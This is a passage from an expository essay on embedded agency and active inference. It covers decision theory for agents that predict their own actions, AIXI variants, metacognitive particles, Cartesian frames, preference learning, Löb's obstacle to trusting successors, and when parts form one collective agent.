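To an observer, the fish in their example is searching for food, but on this account it believes that the water happens to carry it towards food. Its muscles make this prediction come true without the fish knowing that it is the cause.

A strange particle has beliefs about its own actions, but these don't solve Emmy's problem of comparing the five-dollar bill with the ten. The particle's actions contain no noise, so its starting state and the history of its senses determine what it does. Given these, its actual action has probability one and every alternative has probability zero. If the particle takes the ten, calculating what would follow from taking the five still means dividing zero by zero.

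We could avoid this by ignoring the senses and asking what usually happens when the particle acts in a certain way. Friston and colleagues do something similar when they derive expected free energy from the physics. For conservative particles, the expected free energy of a course of action equals its surprisal, so whatever the particle does most often scores best. Suppose an animal can smell storms coming, and it shelters on the one day in ten when there is a storm and forages on the others. Sheltering has a surprisal of 2.30 and foraging 0.11, so foraging scores better, even on a stormy day when it would be fatal. If we take the smell into account, sheltering becomes certain on a stormy day and we can't score foraging at all.

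So the derivation describes which actions are likely, but doesn't explain how an agent should evaluate the actions it won't take. Engineered active inference agents can evaluate them because the designer supplies a table of what each action would do. Many also choose partly at random, so every action has some probability, and the probabilities of outcomes given each action are well defined. If the ten-dollar bill scores five points better, the agent still takes the five about once in 150 tries. But the results of a rare slip can differ from those of a settled policy. For example, a landlord may overlook one missed payment, but not a tenant who never pays.

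### What does an action tell the agent?

Suppose two robots run identical programs and can't communicate. Each can keep one dollar or have three dollars sent to the other. Each robot gets one dollar more by keeping, whatever the other does. But because their programs are identical, both will make the same choice, so each gets three dollars if they both give and one dollar if they both keep.

Causal decision theory recommends keeping, because one robot's choice has no effect on the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends giving, because a robot that gives has learned that its twin gives too. An active inference agent keeps the dollar if its table represents the twin's choice as a fixed hidden fact, like the position of the food in our earlier example, and gives it if the table makes the twin's choice match its own. The designer has to choose between these tables before the agent starts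 planning.

The versions of AIXI also differ on this question. When an agent predicts its actions and perceptions together, a hypothesis that predicted an action gains weight if the agent takes it, so each action is evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter describe this agent, joint AIXI, as following a kind of evidential decision theory. Self-AIXI starts by treating its policy and its environment as independent, so its own choice gives it no evidence about a twin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* points out that one natural way to define the value of an action makes Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist. These formalisms show where the difference between the two theories comes from, but they don't settle which one Emmy should follow.

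### Beliefs about beliefs

Friston and colleagues suggest that an agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs to recognise that it causes its actions. *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles* (Da Costa and Sandved-Smith, 2024) divides a strange particle's internal states into two levels. The lower level influences the higher one only through the senses, so we can interpret the higher level as having beliefs about the lower. For example, someone who suddenly can't taste coffee may notice that their own perception has changed.

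Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, call this passive metacognition. In active metacognition, a second Markov blanket inside the first separates the two levels, and the higher level can change the lower level's beliefs. For example, it might increase the weight the lower level gives to sensory input, which they compare to paying attention.

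They define a sense of agency as the higher level's joint belief about the lower level's internal states and the particle's actions. Its strength is the mutual information between those states and actions. If the higher level thinks the lower level is equally likely to have chosen left or right, and is sure that the arm will follow the choice, the strength is one bit. If it then learns that the choice was left, nothing remains uncertain and the strength falls to zero, so by this measure an agent loses its sense of agency when it finds out what it has decided. The strength can also be the same whether the choice causes the arm to move or an outside signal causes both the choice and the movement.

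Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that the measure will track how people behave when they try to work out which of several moving squares they control. Confirming this would provide useful evidence about the feeling of being in control, but it would not show how to evaluate an action the agent never takes.

They also conjecture that every agent has a "cognitive core", a set of internal states about which it has no beliefs. Each added level makes the agent's beliefs more complex, and at some point the added complexity outweighs the improvement in its predictions. Emmy's model of herself would then always be incomplete. This is plausible for a stack of levels, but an agent could instead have two parts that each have rough beliefs about the other. The exact conditions under which metacognitive particles exist are left to future work.

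### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) begins with a set of possible worlds and treats the division between agent and environment as one of many ways to describe them. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a rule that says which world results from each pair. For an animal with food on one side of it, a frame might look like this:

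| Option | Food on the left | Food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | Left, fed | Left, hungry |
| Go right | Right, hungry | Right, fed |
| Follow the smell | Left, fed | Right, fed |
| Avoid the smell | Right, hungry | Left, hungry |

The animal can control whether it ends up on the left, because one option guarantees this and another prevents it. It can observe where the food is, because for any two options there is a third that matches the first when the food is on the left and the second when it is on the right. If the animal loses its sense of smell, the last two rows disappear and it can no longer observe the food's position. An agent's options therefore determine what it can observe, without a separate list of sensors.

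No fact can be both controllable and observable in this sense. If the animal could both control and observe which side it ends up on, it would have the option "end up on the right if I end up on the left, and on the left if I end up on the right", which no possible world can satisfy. This is relevant to Emmy, who runs into trouble when she treats her own choice as a fact she already knows.

Frames also let us divide the same worlds in different ways. Active inference models usually put the boundary around the brain and count the body as part of the outside world, as *Possible Principles* points out, while most reinforcement learning schemes do not. With frames, we can write down both divisions and compare them, and Garrabrant defines precisely when one agent is a subagent of another. A Markov blanket, by contrast, is supposed to reveal one particular division in the statistics.

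But a frame takes the agent's options as given. In a deterministic world, the animal will do only one of the four things in the table, and the frame doesn't explain what makes the other three possible for it. Garrabrant provides a clear language for choices but doesn't derive those choices from physics. Blankets don't help derive them either, since they summarise what the system does.

### Remaining the same agent

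Robust delegation is about whether a later agent will pursue the goals of an earlier one. In active inference, preferences are part of the agent's model, and *Possible Principles* notes that an agent can learn them from data. Learning may therefore change what the agent wants.

Suppose an agent learns its preferences by counting what happens to it. It starts with counts of 6 for food and 4 for no food, which give preferred probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After a drought with 30 days without food, the counts are 6 and 34 and the preferred probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85, so the agent now prefers going without food. The surprisal of a day without food has fallen from 0.92 to 0.16, so the agent is doing better by its new standard.

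Kulveit's fixed priors, which evolution sets, would protect simple preferences, such as wanting food, from the drought. But in his interview with Filan, Kulveit doubts that DNA contains enough information to specify something like a career, so people must learn their more complex goals. This leaves open which changes in the learned goals an agent should accept.

Planning doesn't settle the question either, because the formula for expected free energy doesn't specify which preferences to use when they change. Suppose the agent can either make the same change deliberately and then sit still every day, or keep its old preferences and find food every day. By its present preferences, sitting still scores 0.92 a day and eating scores 0.51, where lower is better, so it should refuse the change. If it scores the first option by its future preferences, sitting still scores only 0.16, so it should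 accept.

An agent's boundary doesn't show whether its goals have survived. A person's values can change completely while their skin stays the same, and a program that copies its goals to another computer then runs on two separate machines. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just a set of bits in the computation that runs the universe, and the universe can rewrite them like any other bits. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness, but are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

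*Possible Principles* suggests that an artificial agent should infer other agents' models of the world, including their preferences, and then act to fulfil those preferences. Emmy might build a successor that learns her goals this way. However, behaviour depends on both beliefs and preferences. If Emmy never opens a certain door, her successor can't tell from this whether she dislikes what is behind it or wrongly believes it is locked.

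Researchers who work on self-modifying agents study when an agent can prove that its successor is safe. Suppose Emmy's successor acts only after proving that an action is safe, and Emmy reasons in the same formal system. To trust her successor without checking each proof, she needs to prove that anything the system proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. If it could prove this conditional for every statement S, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

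Active inference avoids the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but it doesn't offer a comparable guarantee of safety. Reflective AIXI doesn't offer one either, because it assumes unlimited computing power and so has little reason to build a faster successor. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly builds better versions of itself.

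### When do parts form one agent?

*The Markov blankets of life* describes organisms as "Markov blankets of Markov blankets", so a cell and the animal it belongs to can both be agents. Kulveit uses the term hierarchical agency for agents made of other agents, such as companies made of people. Game theory describes how agents on the same level interact, and Kulveit wants a comparable theory of how a whole interacts with its parts.

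Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, provide a case in which the relationship is exact. Each agent in a network chooses "up" (+1) or "down" (−1). It sees its neighbours' choices, infers a hidden state that they are all supposed to reflect, and then chooses up with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2(ζ + γS))).

S is the sum of the choices made by an agent's neighbours, γ is how reliable the agent considers those neighbours, and ζ is the agent's initial leaning. If we fix some agents' choices as data, the other agents' choices become random samples from the exact Bayesian posterior over the rest of the network, so the group performs an inference that no member performs alone.

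This depends on the agents choosing one at a time. Two agents with γ = 0.5 and no initial leaning agree 73 per cent of the time in the long run if they take turns, but only half the time if they choose simultaneously, because each then responds to the other's previous choice. It also depends on members considering each other equally reliable. Suppose one agent tends to match the other's choice, the other tends to do the opposite of the first's, and a coin decides which of them chooses next. They again agree half the time, so snapshots of the pair look the same as snapshots of two agents that ignore each other.

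Even when all the conditions hold, the group only infers and doesn't select actions to reach preferred outcomes. Heins and colleagues therefore call it a passive agent. They say their result conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active inference agents "all the way down".

*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) studies a group in which one member passes on observations, between 4 and 100 internal members vote on what to do, and another member carries out the decision. The group repeatedly chooses among three options that produce a particular outcome with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The paper then fits a single active inference model to the group's behaviour and estimates the group's action precision, which measures how consistently an agent takes the action it considers best.

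When the internal members were identical and the group followed each option in proportion to its votes, the group had the same precision as its members. When it always followed the most popular option, its precision was much higher. For example, if each of 100 members picks the best option 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks equally among the rest, proportional voting also picks the best option 60 per cent of the time, while the most popular option is almost always the best one. When members wanted different outcomes, the group's precision fell sharply because the fitted model treated their disagreement as noise.

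This is a useful method, but a model that fits a group's behaviour may fail to capture what happens inside the group. For example, an indecisive agent and a group whose members firmly oppose one another may behave identically. Waade and colleagues also built the group's boundary by hand and chose the type of model in advance. They acknowledge that a group need not have a suitable model of its environment.

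### Combining preferences

In one simple case, parts with different preferences do act exactly like a single agent. They need to have the same beliefs and choose the plan with the lowest weighted sum of their expected costs, using fixed weights that add up to one. Since each part's cost for an outcome is the negative logarithm of its preferred probability, the whole then acts like one agent with preferences

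P*(o) ∝ P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … ,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights.

Suppose one part gives three outcomes preferred probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the combined preferences are 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the whole most prefers the second outcome, which is neither part's first choice.

This can fail if the parts have different beliefs. Two people may agree to a bet because each expects to win, but a single agent would have no reason to bet against itself. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* models how members of a group align their expectations through dialogue and interaction, which would help meet the condition of shared beliefs.

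Whether the whole has consistent preferences also depends on how it combines those of its parts. Suppose three parts rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the whole decides each comparison by majority, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two votes to one. No fixed ranking can explain these choices, even though each part's ranking is consistent.

An agent made of parts also has to keep those parts working towards its goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes how cells with small goals, such as keeping their chemistry stable, can together pursue a much larger one, such as regrowing an axolotl's limb. When the cells change, the collective can reach the same goal in a different way. In newts, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer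 of them form the same tube, and a single huge cell can bend round to form it alone.

Pezzulo and Levin add that an organism's parts keep changing, so it must constantly realign them with its larger goals. Cancer is an example of this failing. The patient's skin still separates the body from its surroundings, and each tumour cell still has its membrane. We therefore can't tell from nested boundaries whether the parts are working for the whole, which is the question in subsystem alignment.

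Members of a group don't always need their own copy of the group's model. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) builds a generative model for a whole school of fish, which gives the school a belief about the direction in which the water gets darker. It hypothesizes that the school infers this direction through its collective movement. Many earlier models instead gave each individual a smaller version of the group's model.

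### Joining systems and joining inferences

In *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems* (2020), David Jaz Myers gives more general results about systems built by connecting the outputs of some systems to the inputs of others. He proves that we can find the resting states, repeating cycles and paths of the combined system by matching those of its parts.

In the simple case of the heater and the room, matching the heater's resting states with the room's gives the joint resting state we found earlier. But matching resting states doesn't tell us whether the combined system is stable. If something else holds the room at exactly 20 degrees, the heater never corrects an error in its output, but when the heater and room interact, the error is corrected.

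Toby St Clere Smithe's *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020) proves that we can infer backwards through a chain of steps by inverting each step and combining the results. Suppose the coin in our earlier example lands heads 90 per cent of the time, while the sensor and the lamp are each still right nine times in ten. Before we see the lamp, the probability that the sensor reported heads is 0.82. Seeing the lamp show heads raises it to 0.976. The coin is heads with probability 0.988 if the report was heads and 0.5 if it was tails. Averaging these, weighted by the updated probability of each report, gives 0.976, the same answer as applying Bayes' theorem to the coin and lamp directly.

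Smithe proves that this works whenever each stage starts from the expectations implied by the previous stage. If whoever reads the lamp instead assumes that heads and tails reports are equally common, the two steps give 0.94. So separate agents with their own expectations don't automatically combine into one correct reasoner. Smithe's later work on compositional active inference extends the approach to approximate beliefs and to the dynamical systems that compute them.

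These theorems would help someone who already knows an agent's parts and how they connect. They show how local inferences can combine into a correct inference for the whole, but not that parts with conflicting preferences will cooperate.

### How supporters and sceptics judge the project

Friston and colleagues regard the free energy principle as a method that applies to any "thing" and "dissolves the bright lines between physics, biology and psychology". They see its breadth as an advantage because the same mathematics connects control theory, economics and neuroscience. *Possible Principles* presents active inference as the basis of a research programme for building artificial agents that understand what others want.

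Kulveit is more cautious. He is sympathetic to active inference because he thinks we would have a better chance of aligning AI systems if we had something like a physics of intelligent systems rather than a collection of heuristics. But he is unsure whether trying to explain everything with the free energy principle is too ambitious.

Heins and colleagues work within active inference and still conclude that a group of inferring agents does not necessarily perform inference as a whole. They object to assuming that agency appears at every scale, though they hope that others will find more cases in which it does.

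Wyeth and Hutter have a mixed view of the rival approach. They think that reflective AIXI neatly resolves the problems they found in joint AIXI, but also that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to study agents that stand outside their worlds.
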